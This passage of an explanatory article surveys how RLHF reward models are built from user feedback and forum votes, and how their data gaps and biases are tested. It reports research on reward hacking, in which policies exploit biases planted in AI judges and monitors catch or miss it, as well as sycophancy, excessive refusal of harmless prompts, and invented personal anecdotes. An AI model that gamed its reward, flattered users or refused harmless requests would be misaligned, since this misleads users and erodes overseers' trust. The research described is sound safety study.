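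To build a training set, they had the language model assign each message to one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes related follow-up questions, on the theory that an interested user asks for more. They told the model to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong. They then reclassified about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a nearby response on the same topic, and discarded the other neutral cases. This left 186,000 labeled responses.

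Users also complained when the model had correctly refused a dangerous request. The team found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset, and corrected their labels. With the correction, the smaller of the team's two reward models scored the refusal higher on 90.4% of benchmark prompts where refusing was right, up from 28.5%. But its accuracy on harmless prompts, where answering was right, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Correcting a few hundred labels made the model score refusals higher in general, so a developer who makes this correction should also check for excessive refusal.

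The results are otherwise encouraging. On one standard benchmark, the larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, was less accurate than most models trained on comparisons. It was more accurate than all of them on a harder benchmark, where the wrong answer often has the more attractive style. When Peng and colleagues used it to train a Llama model with online DPO, the Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an established reward model trained on comparisons was used.

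The five levels also put responses to different prompts on a common scale, which comparisons within a prompt do not. On 948 held-out responses, the reward model was better than comparison-trained ones at separating responses that users had accepted from those they had rejected. But the test labels came from the same kind of automatic reading as the training labels, which gave this reward model an advantage.

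### What users can tell that raters can't

Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the model's users. An annotator can judge whether a cover letter reads well, but the applicant knows whether it is accurate. A user who pastes an error message back into the chat has run the code in the project it was meant for. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

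Users are also far more varied than a team of contractors. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets of equal size, one from ten times as many people as the other. The reward models that learned from more people were consistently more accurate.

Real use can also reveal failures that a reward model misses. For the twelfth version of Meta's character model, a reward model trained on annotators' judgments of user conversations scored the new responses higher 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, the number of people using the characters barely changed, and their use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning and try to keep the predicted win rate below 65%. However, the live test measured engagement,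 which was the product's goal, and people may keep chatting even when it isn't good for them.

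## Using votes and edits found on the internet

People on public websites have already judged a great deal of text by voting on one another's answers and undoing one another's bad edits. A developer can turn these records into comparisons without hiring raters or waiting for a chatbot's users to react. The website's users, rather than the development team, then ask the questions, write the responses and choose the better ones, and they do so without a chatbot in mind.

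### How pages become pairs

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used such records for preference model pretraining. This is an extra training stage for a reward model, between ordinary language model training and training on raters' comparisons. The hope is that millions of cheap pairs will teach the model what people generally consider better, so that it needs fewer expensive ones. The team at Anthropic made pairs from three sources:

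- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites (5.8 million pairs). Each answer's score was the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the asker had accepted the answer. A pair consisted of two answers to the same question with different scores.
- Reddit, a site of topic-based discussion communities (1.1 million pairs). The team took two comment threads under the same post that differed only in their last comment, and labeled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. It used only communities that it considered to be of high quality.
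- Wikipedia (1.4 million pairs). When an editor had reverted suspected vandalism, the restored section counted as better than the vandalized one.

Under the scoring rule for Stack Exchange, answers with 5 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair. If the asker has accepted the answer with 5 upvotes, it scores 4 and wins, although twice as many people voted for the other one.

Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained models on small sets of comparisons about summaries, everyday common sense and ethics. With only 500 comparisons, the pretraining clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, it still helped the large models, but less.

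The gains depended on two details of the training. First, the team replaced each ranking with two simpler judgments. If answer A had beaten answer B, the model learned to prefer A labeled "good" to A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" to B labeled "good". Compared with training on the original rankings, this raised later accuracy by 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and by 2 points with 5,000, probably because a website's exact ranking may conflict with what raters want later, and the model then has to unlearn it.

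Second, the model had to learn to imitate the better text in each pair. Without this, it eventually did worse than a model with no preference pretraining. The team suspects that the model learned trivial features, such as length, when trained on the comparisons alone.

### The timestamp rule

Vote counts favor older comments, which have had more time to collect votes. Anthropic's team describes no correction for this in its Reddit pairs. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, a public collection of 385,563 pairs from 18 Reddit communities, corrects for it by including only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

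Suppose four people answer a question on the same day.

| Comment | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 41 |
| B | 10:00 | 12 |
| C | 13:00 | 26 |
| D | 20:00 | 14 |

Four comments make six pairs, and the rule keeps two of them, C over B and D over B. In the other four, the earlier comment has the higher score, possibly because it had more time to collect votes. For example, if 200 people read A, 100 read C, and nobody downvoted either, then 20% of A's readers upvoted it, compared with 25% of C's, so a label favoring A would be wrong.

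The rule is cautious, but it has side effects. A has by far the highest score but doesn't appear in any pair. The first comment under a post can only be the rejected one in a pair, and the last can only be the preferred one. People who comment late can correct or add to earlier answers, so a reward model could learn to favor text that sounds like a reply to other answers. This would be another case of features that always occur together.

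The rule also corrects only for time, but other things affect how many people see a comment. If D's first few readers happen to like it, it may move above B on the page, and from then on more people will see D even though B is older. Stanford's researchers also point out that scores are public and a high score makes further upvotes more likely, so the totals may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. The rule also sets no minimum time between the comments. When they are posted seconds apart, the earlier one has almost no head start, and a few chance votes early on can decide which one scores higher.

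Other filters determine which questions and answers are included. A post must have a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2, so answers that readers disliked don't appear even as the less-preferred answer in a pair. The researchers began with each community's 1,000 highest-scoring posts and searched for similar ones, which favors popular questions. The two communities about cooking and baking supply a quarter of the pairs, and the one where people ask doctors questions supplies 2%.

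A reward model can learn to predict these labels fairly well. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) reports 83% accuracy on the dataset. A policy trained for helpfulness against such a model beat a baseline in 63% of comparisons judged by another language model. But the accuracy figure can't reveal the biases described above, because the test pairs went through the same rule as the training pairs. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds pairs from Stack Exchange.

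### Close votes

A simple win or loss treats D's 14-to-12 win over B the same as C's 26-to-12 win over B. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give a real example from the Stanford data, in which someone asks why recipes contain so much sugar. One comment, which explains that sugar balances the rich ingredients in a cheesecake, has 101 votes, and three others have 15, 14 and 9. The usual labels treat 15 against 14 as being as decisive as 101 against 9.

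Their remedy is to train toward a probability:

probability that the first is better = (its votes + 1) / (both comments' votes + 2)

This gives 91% for 101 against 9, 52% for 15 against 14, and 54% for D against B. In a test with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the change raised the win rate over the starting model from 42% to 52%. With a smaller model, the difference was within the margin of error.

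The formula treats the votes as if each voter had chosen between the two comments. But Reddit users vote on each comment separately, and many never read both. A comment can therefore appear to win by a wide margin just because ten times as many people saw it.

### Who votes, and on what

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded all the Reddit activity of 309 volunteers for a year. The volunteers were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. They cast 73% of their votes on posts without first opening the content or the comments. These figures are for posts, while the training pairs use comments, whose text is usually visible on the page. Since Reddit ranks posts partly by votes, the top post may get more attention because it is better.

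Two experiments on question-and-answer pages separate the effect of an answer's position from that of its quality. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, showed paid workers real Stack Exchange questions with eight answers each. They sorted the answers by random scores, which they told the workers were earlier votes. The top four answers got 68% of the choices, although their order was random. They also studied a 2009 change on Stack Exchange, which began to shuffle tied answers instead of listing them from oldest to newest. They found that a slightly higher position could raise an answer's chance of getting a vote by up to 30%.

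Voters also take cues from the asker. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analyzed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. Users were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, though its text was the same. Anthropic's scoring rule therefore counts acceptance twice, once as the extra point and again through the votes it attracts. Voters also favored answers that took up more of the page, and relied more on such cues when there were more answers to read.

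Most votes come from a small minority of users, and it matters whose votes count. In a sample of about two million Reddit votes, He, Gordon and colleagues (2023), in *Cura*, found that the most active 10% of users had cast 86%. On average, these users voted about 55 times as often as the rest. The sample covers only people who had made their votes public, so the exact share may differ for Reddit as a whole. The researchers also used a model to predict which posts in a community for teenagers would be upvoted by members of a feminist community and by members of a men's rights community. The two selections were strikingly different.

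### How well forum votes transfer

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *WorldPM* that whether forum votes make good training data depends on the forum. The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different website. They then measured how often each copy picked the preferred or correct response in standard tests of reward models, where guessing would score about 50%.

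| Training data | Votes from Chatbot Arena | Questions with checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 60.2% | 64.3% | 72.3% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

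The last three columns are mixed tests, which cover helpful and harmless answers as well as subjects such as code and mathematics. Stack Exchange data did better than Reddit and Quora data on every test, and came close to the existing reward model or beat it.

Bad labels probably explain much of Quora's poor result. When the researchers used another reward model to remove the Quora pairs it disagreed with, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4%. The same filter barely changed the result for Stack Exchange, which the researchers attribute to the site's stricter quality control. They didn't report this test for Reddit. They also don't mention correcting for a comment's age, so Reddit's low scores don't show how well the Stanford rule works.

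A model trained only on answers about mathematics agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters as often as one trained on all of Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. Stanford's researchers, however, warn that a model trained on the cooking questions in their Reddit data will do poorly on questions about cars. Reddit's communities may differ more in what they reward than Stack Exchange's do, but neither group tested this explanation.

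The Alibaba team trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. As training went on, the models kept getting better at spotting factual errors and off-topic answers, and the largest also kept improving on mathematics, code and factual knowledge. But the models stopped improving early, or got worse, at predicting which answers Chatbot Arena's voters, trained raters or GPT-4 would prefer. So models trained on these votes seem to learn to recognize correct and relevant answers, which have much in common across subjects, more than to match people's tastes.

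Part of the conflict over taste concerns length. Early in training, the models were right about 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the pairs won by shorter answers then rose slowly, as the models learned to rely less on length. Chatbot Arena's voters and GPT-4 often favor longer or more heavily formatted answers, so a model that stops favoring them can score lower when measured against those preferences. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain the lack of progress.

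As in Anthropic's work, the pretraining helped most when there were few comparisons from other sources. When the team trained the largest model further on about 7,000 human comparisons, the pretraining raised its accuracy on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.5%.

### What forum posts rarely contain

These tests measure how a reward model ranks the kinds of response they contain. A good average score is weak evidence about behavior that is rare in both the tests and the forums, and forums lack much of the behavior people expect from an assistant.

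Forum data rarely includes polite refusals to vote on, for example, because people who don't want to answer a question usually just don't post. Dangerous requests are scarce too, because moderators remove many of them. Stanford's researchers advise against using their dataset to reduce harm, since they didn't design it to include toxic content. The Alibaba models still learned to recognize most harmful responses in safety tests, perhaps with help from their original training on web text. But late in training they became more wary of harmless requests that only sound dangerous. For the largest model, the pretraining also didn't consistently improve safety after further training on human comparisons.

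Long conversations are also rare. The Stanford data contains only direct replies to a post and leaves out comments by the person who asked, so it has no examples of users explaining what they meant. Stack Exchange removes posts that are likely to start a discussion, and replies with little substance seldom last. A short clarifying question, which may be the best response an assistant can give, will therefore rarely appear as a winning answer. Forum users also don't carry out tasks for the asker over many steps or work through a private document.

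Forum answers also contain claims of personal experience, which an assistant should avoid. In the example about sugar, three of the four comments draw on the writer's experience of baking or eating desserts, and one writer is a pastry chef in Brazil. Such details can make a person's advice more credible, but an AI system that wrote them would be lying. Forum voters have no reason to penalize them, so a developer who wants the reward model to penalize them needs comparisons from people who know they are judging a machine.

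## Testing a reward model for gaps in its data

Every source of judgments leaves something out, so a team should look for the gaps before it trains a policy. The easiest check is to count what raters have judged. Other checks need new labels or a training run, but they can find gaps that counting misses.

### Counting prompts and responses

Suppose a team has 1,000 comparisons, which contain 2,000 responses. It sorts the prompts and responses into types and counts how many responses of each type the raters judged.

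| Prompt type | Full answer | Clarifying question | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 1,120 | 60 | 20 |
| Medical | 430 | 0 | 170 |
| Coding | 190 | 10 | 0 |

No rater has judged a clarifying question in reply to a medical prompt, but the reward model will still score one, probably by extrapolating from everyday advice. Suppose raters compared 60 clarifying questions about everyday advice with full answers and preferred the question 15 times. The reward model then scores a clarifying question about 1.1 points below a full answer. If this difference carries over to medicine, the policy will learn not to ask clarifying questions there, such as how long someone's chest pain has lasted.

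To check, the team writes a clarifying question and a full answer for each of 100 medical prompts and sends the pairs to raters. If raters choose the clarifying question 60 times when the reward model predicted 25, the model extrapolated poorly to the empty cell. If they choose it 27 times, the extrapolation was about right on average.

A high count in a cell can also be misleading. If raters mostly compared the 170 medical refusals with one another, the data contain little evidence about whether people prefer a refusal to an answer. The team should therefore also count how often raters compared each type of response with the others.

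The counts don't show gaps within a category. In the earlier example, every pair contained an accurate, flattering answer and an inaccurate, plain one. All of these answers would go in the "full answer" column, so coverage would look excellent. Finer categories help, but 20 prompt types and 10 response types already make 200 cells, many of them nearly empty.

It's worth testing a reward model on each type of prompt separately. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, showed no preference for lists across a broad mixture of prompts but a strong one when users asked how to do an everyday task. The same model averages 84.1 on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 test, with 96.7 for safety and only 66.3 for following precise instructions.

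### The rule of three

Once a team has chosen a cell, it needs to know how many cases to test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a team tests 300 random medical prompts and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A service that answers 100,000 medical questions a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily. The team needs 3,000 cases without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

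The limit applies only to the population that the team sampled. If the team draws 300 prompts from all traffic and 2% of traffic is medical, the sample will contain about six medical prompts. Even if there are no failures among those six, the medical failure rate could still be as high as 39%. If the team fixes the failures it finds, it needs to retest on newly sampled prompts, because the rule assumes a random sample and the old prompts no longer are one.

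A failure also has to be something a checker can recognize, such as a higher score for dangerous advice than for safe advice. Ordinary disagreements with raters shouldn't count as failures, because raters disagree with one another in about a quarter of comparisons, and even an excellent reward model would often fail by that standard.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. The prompts and responses in these comparisons come from the same sources as the training data, so a kind of comparison that is missing from the training data will usually be missing from the test as well.

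In a more demanding test, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one of the reward models and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust.

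This test can find errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half, but not a gap that both halves share, such as the one in the flattery data. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

Splitting the data also leaves the pretrained model unchanged. To test that model's influence, a team can train reward models on the same comparisons but from different base models. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained this way differed in their values, and traced the differences to the probabilities that the base models assign to words. They also derived usable reward scores from those probabilities, and the scores showed the same biases. A team could therefore look for such biases before collecting any comparisons.

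### Answers written to fool the model

People can also write test cases that the training process would never produce. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on an existing set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it was right 86% of the time. Another group had reported an average human score of 75%. But the reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each between an honest admission of ignorance and a polished, misleading answer.

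In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologizes for not knowing and suggests a web search. The other claims to have searched a government website and explains the Electoral College in detail, but wrongly says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model strongly preferred the second response.

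Anthropic's researchers wrote that response, but they had trained the reward model only on responses by language models. Bai and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain the error. The raters may also have contributed. The researchers didn't expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred responses with broken web links. If so, adding more human-written responses would not fix the problem unless raters also checked the facts in them.

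Tests like this can show that a failure exists, but not how common it is, because the writers chose the cases for their difficulty. The tests also cover only the tricks the writers thought of.

### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model may give long answers higher scores because they are often better, or because it rewards length itself. To find out which, a tester can change the length of an answer, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the score changes.

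Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would carry any other changes that rewriting tends to introduce. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

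Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too. A reward model's strong preference for a feature therefore doesn't show a blind spot by itself. The tester also needs to know what people prefer when only that feature changes.

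The researchers also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices in these pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favor features that people slightly disliked.

To look for the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time. The models may have turned a small imbalance in the training pairs into a much stronger preference. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers didn't retrain the models on balanced data to confirm this explanation.

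As a remedy, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. Further training on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, reduced the average rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, while the models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test, barely changed.

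But conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favored these features more than people did, so the new pairs made them overcorrect. Overcorrection is a risk whenever the feature appears only in losing responses. The ties described earlier, in which either version is equally likely to win, would push a model toward ignoring the feature instead of penalizing it. But ties would be wrong for structure, because people did prefer it.

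In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs that newer reward models overcorrect for length. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times that length. An older reward model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, penalized the padded answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

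All five models that Fein and colleagues tested also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure," accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher. A policy trained with such a model would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by finding and removing a direction in the model's internal representation that matched each feature. This method did not work for sycophancy.

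### Finding features that nobody listed

One-feature tests require a list of candidate features, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for them. A language model reads scored responses and proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models then edit responses to add or remove each feature. The program keeps features that raise the reward model's score but that a separate AI judge rates unfavorably, tries variations of them, and repeats the process.

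On 20 topics, this produced 17 candidates, of which 10 passed a final test on new prompts. One was triple spacing between words in replies to questions about politics. Another led the researchers to find, more broadly, that when users asked about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the score by an average of 2.5 points. The AI judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

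The program found the spacing bias partly by luck, because a typo in one sampled response prompted a series of suggestions about typography. The search can easily miss a feature that never appears in the samples, and it discards any feature that the AI judge also favors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead looks for explanations where the reward model's scores conflict with human preferences. It keeps an explanation only if editing the responses in both directions changes the scores as predicted. This method doesn't rely on an AI judge's preferences, but it can only start from pairs that people have judged.

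### How little data a bias needs

A cell with only a few examples can do more harm than an empty one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed all responses with a given format from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted response always won. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

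| Biased pairs added | Chooses the version with bold text | Chooses the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. These few pairs probably had such a large effect because no other pairs contained the format, so nothing in the data contradicted them. A coverage table would show the low count, but a team would also have to check which response won in each pair.

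Policy training then amplified the bias. Policies used more bold text and lists after training with the biased reward models. The increase was larger when they generated new responses for scoring during training than when they learned from a fixed set of responses.

Deleting every response that contained bold text or lists was a poor remedy for formatting bias, because it removed 57% of the pairs and the reward model's accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons in RewardBench fell from 71% to 64%. Giving the reward model a separate output to absorb the effect of formatting removed most of the bias without this drop. RewardBench would have revealed little of this bias, because fewer than 2% of the pairs in any of its categories had bold text in only one response.

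### Reading what an optimized policy writes

The tests described so far use responses that someone chose. Training a policy against the reward model produces high-scoring responses without anyone having to choose them, so a team can do a trial training run, read the highest-scoring responses, and look for habits that people would dislike.

To study how well such testing works, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge. The judge scored responses against written criteria and gave a bonus for one extra feature, such as particular words or self-praise. This setup differs from a reward model fitted to human comparisons, but the researchers knew what the policy could exploit.

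The policy exploited the planted bias in six of eight runs. Exploitation began between about step 68 and step 478 of training, so a 200-step trial would have missed it in three of those six runs. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bias, although it was still in the judge. A trial without exploitation therefore shows only that this policy didn't find a weakness in the time it had. Policies tended to find a bias sooner when the favored feature already occurred often in good answers.

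A response can look fine on its own, so the researchers built an AI agent that compares responses from early and late in training. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its better version was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed the exploitation in all three runs on medical questions.

General benchmarks can also miss the damage. After training with the self-praise bias on instruction-following tasks, the policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark with an AI judge, it scored higher with the bias (10.5) than without it (8.5). The researchers suspect that the AI judge gives higher scores for some of the same habits.

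*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) explores optimizing the written instructions a model receives instead of its parameters. This makes exploits of the reward model easier to inspect, because a person can look for them in the instructions. This should work best for exploits that are easy to put into words.

### Drawing tests from real traffic

To estimate how often a problem occurs in use, the team can complement these searches with tests on a random sample of recent user requests. It can run the earlier check for stale data on these requests, comparing raters' choices with the reward model's predictions for each type of prompt. The rule of three then applies to traffic from that period.

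Malik and colleagues took most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from real conversations, but they didn't aim for a random sample. They selected about 3,000 good prompts in the areas they wanted to test, then checked them by hand and kept 1,865. They took the 450 safety prompts from an existing research collection. The benchmark is therefore more realistic than one made of exam questions, but a reward model's error rate on it is not an estimate of its error rate in use.

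Even a random sample will contain few rare requests, and it can't include requests that users have not yet thought to make. The choice of measure also matters. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on real users before launch, but mostly measured their immediate approval.

### What benchmark scores predict

Many teams choose a reward model by its benchmark score, and whether this works depends on how they will use the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, and the correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87. The scores predicted the results of the policy training described earlier less well. Reward models that matched the policy produced similar results even though their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, and some of the top scorers, built on a different base model, hardly improved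 the policy.

Picking the best of 16 responses uses only what the original model already writes. Policy training can move the model toward responses unlike any in the benchmark, which probably explains part of the difference.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give another reason: some scoring errors do no harm. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt score 0.6 on average. If the reward model gives a bad response 0.2 and a better one 0.1, the benchmark counts an error, but training generally makes both less likely. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 instead, the benchmark counts the same error, but training favors the bad response. An error can even help if it gives a low score to a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise settle on.

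They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores harmless errors. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 for every version and was sometimes negative.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar problem in the development of a larger model. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results after RLHF, and how easily the policy could exploit them mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, but answer length stayed much more stable when the reward model had 72 billion parameters.

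A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict later results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual user's preferences. It reports a significantly higher correlation with later results than other benchmarks, both for picking the best response and for policy training. For a general assistant, a team can use benchmarks to rule out weak reward models, then run short trials of the rest with its own policy and prompts and have people judge the responses.

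## Who controls the sample, and who can check it

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe several groups that influence whom the model is aligned to, each in a different way. These are the contractors, the customers, and the researchers themselves, who wrote the rating instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The paper also notes that a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

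For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the customer base toward the company's networks. Everyone else had no influence on the sample, and the cap on each customer's prompts didn't change that.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that the method can align a model with a specific group. They don't claim that these were the right people to learn from, and they think no model can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest that when a text affects a minority, raters from that minority might count for more. Their own data would have made this difficult, because to save money they usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, which hides disagreement.

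### What each group can leave out

The same division of control exists in later projects, with more groups involved.

| Who | What they control | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Prompt sources, filters, the models that write responses, rating instructions | Languages, sensitive topics, answers that none of the models write |
| Product teams | Which user reactions count, and what to test before launch | Harm that users notice only later |
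| Data vendors | Which workers get which tasks, and whose work passes quality checks | Careful raters with unusual opinions |
| Paying customers | The prompts they submit | The interests of their own users |
| Active users | Which answers get a reaction | The views of people who never react |
| Red-team leads | Testers, topics and time | Attacks that need expertise nobody on the team has |

Many of these omissions can't be detected from the finished dataset. Suppose a team collects 10,000 comparisons, 400 of them about grief, and discards the 2,000 with the weakest preferences. If 300 of the discarded comparisons are about grief, only 100 remain, and grief's share of the data falls from 4% to 1.25%. Nobody decided to cut grief, and an outsider who receives only the remaining 8,000 comparisons can't tell that a filter removed most of the examples about it.

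Outsiders also know little about how vendors assign work. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets available for analysis usually contain prompts, responses and votes, and often the time of each vote. They don't reliably identify raters and often lack records of which tasks each rater received.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk need such records to test their hypothesis that stressful work changes what raters prefer. A vendor might have the same people label violent material and then compare supportive replies. If the first task made many of them favor more emotional replies, their votes would shift together, and checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the shift. This is still a hypothesis, and there is little public evidence about strain among people who compare responses.

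Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that users of a finished chatbot can't find out who the annotators were or what biases they had. The paper includes a screenshot of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two answers, and Lodoen and Orchard could only presume that OpenAI would use the choice to train a reward model.

### What OpenAI changed after the GPT-4o rollback

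Noticing a problem doesn't help much if the people who notice it can't stop a launch. OpenAI says it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite some expert testers' unease because users had responded well in a trial. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, and that management approved it anyway to prioritize engagement. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to measurements of users' behavior than to its staff's judgment.

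On May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behavior, including deception, reliability and personality, could block a launch. Qualitative warnings could be enough, even if trials with users looked good.
- Interested users could opt in to test some models before release.
- Tests before launch would cover sycophancy.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

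The best evidence of follow-through comes from the sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. If the same grader produced both the training scores and the test results, GPT-5 may have partly learned to satisfy that grader, in which case the figures would overstate the improvement.

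Tests for emotional reliance took longer. In May, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on the subject was not yet part of its launch process. In October, after GPT-5 had launched, it added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its standard safety testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on the new tests, only 51% of an August version of ChatGPT's default model's responses on emotional reliance and 27% of those on mental health complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 98% and 93% for the October version. The August version had therefore launched without tests that would have exposed serious weaknesses. OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so these figures don't measure how often the August version failed in ordinary use.

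There is less evidence that OpenAI now blocks launches over a model's personality. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking abilities and capacity to act autonomously. The tests show that the company will make behavior a condition of use when it considers the danger serious, but not that a flattering chatbot would fail its launch review.

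OpenAI also still controls early testing. For the preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI contacted selected organizations directly. Individuals weren't eligible, and there was no public application or waitlist. The preview gave less access than the opt-in phase OpenAI had described, although the company had promised that phase only "in some cases."

OpenAI often publishes notes about ChatGPT updates, but they don't always include limitations. An autumn 2026 entry in its release notes lists faster responses, better use of plugins and parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro, and mentions no drawbacks.

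These promises mostly concern how OpenAI tests and releases a model after training. They don't give anyone outside the company a say in which prompts and responses raters judge.

### What the public got to choose

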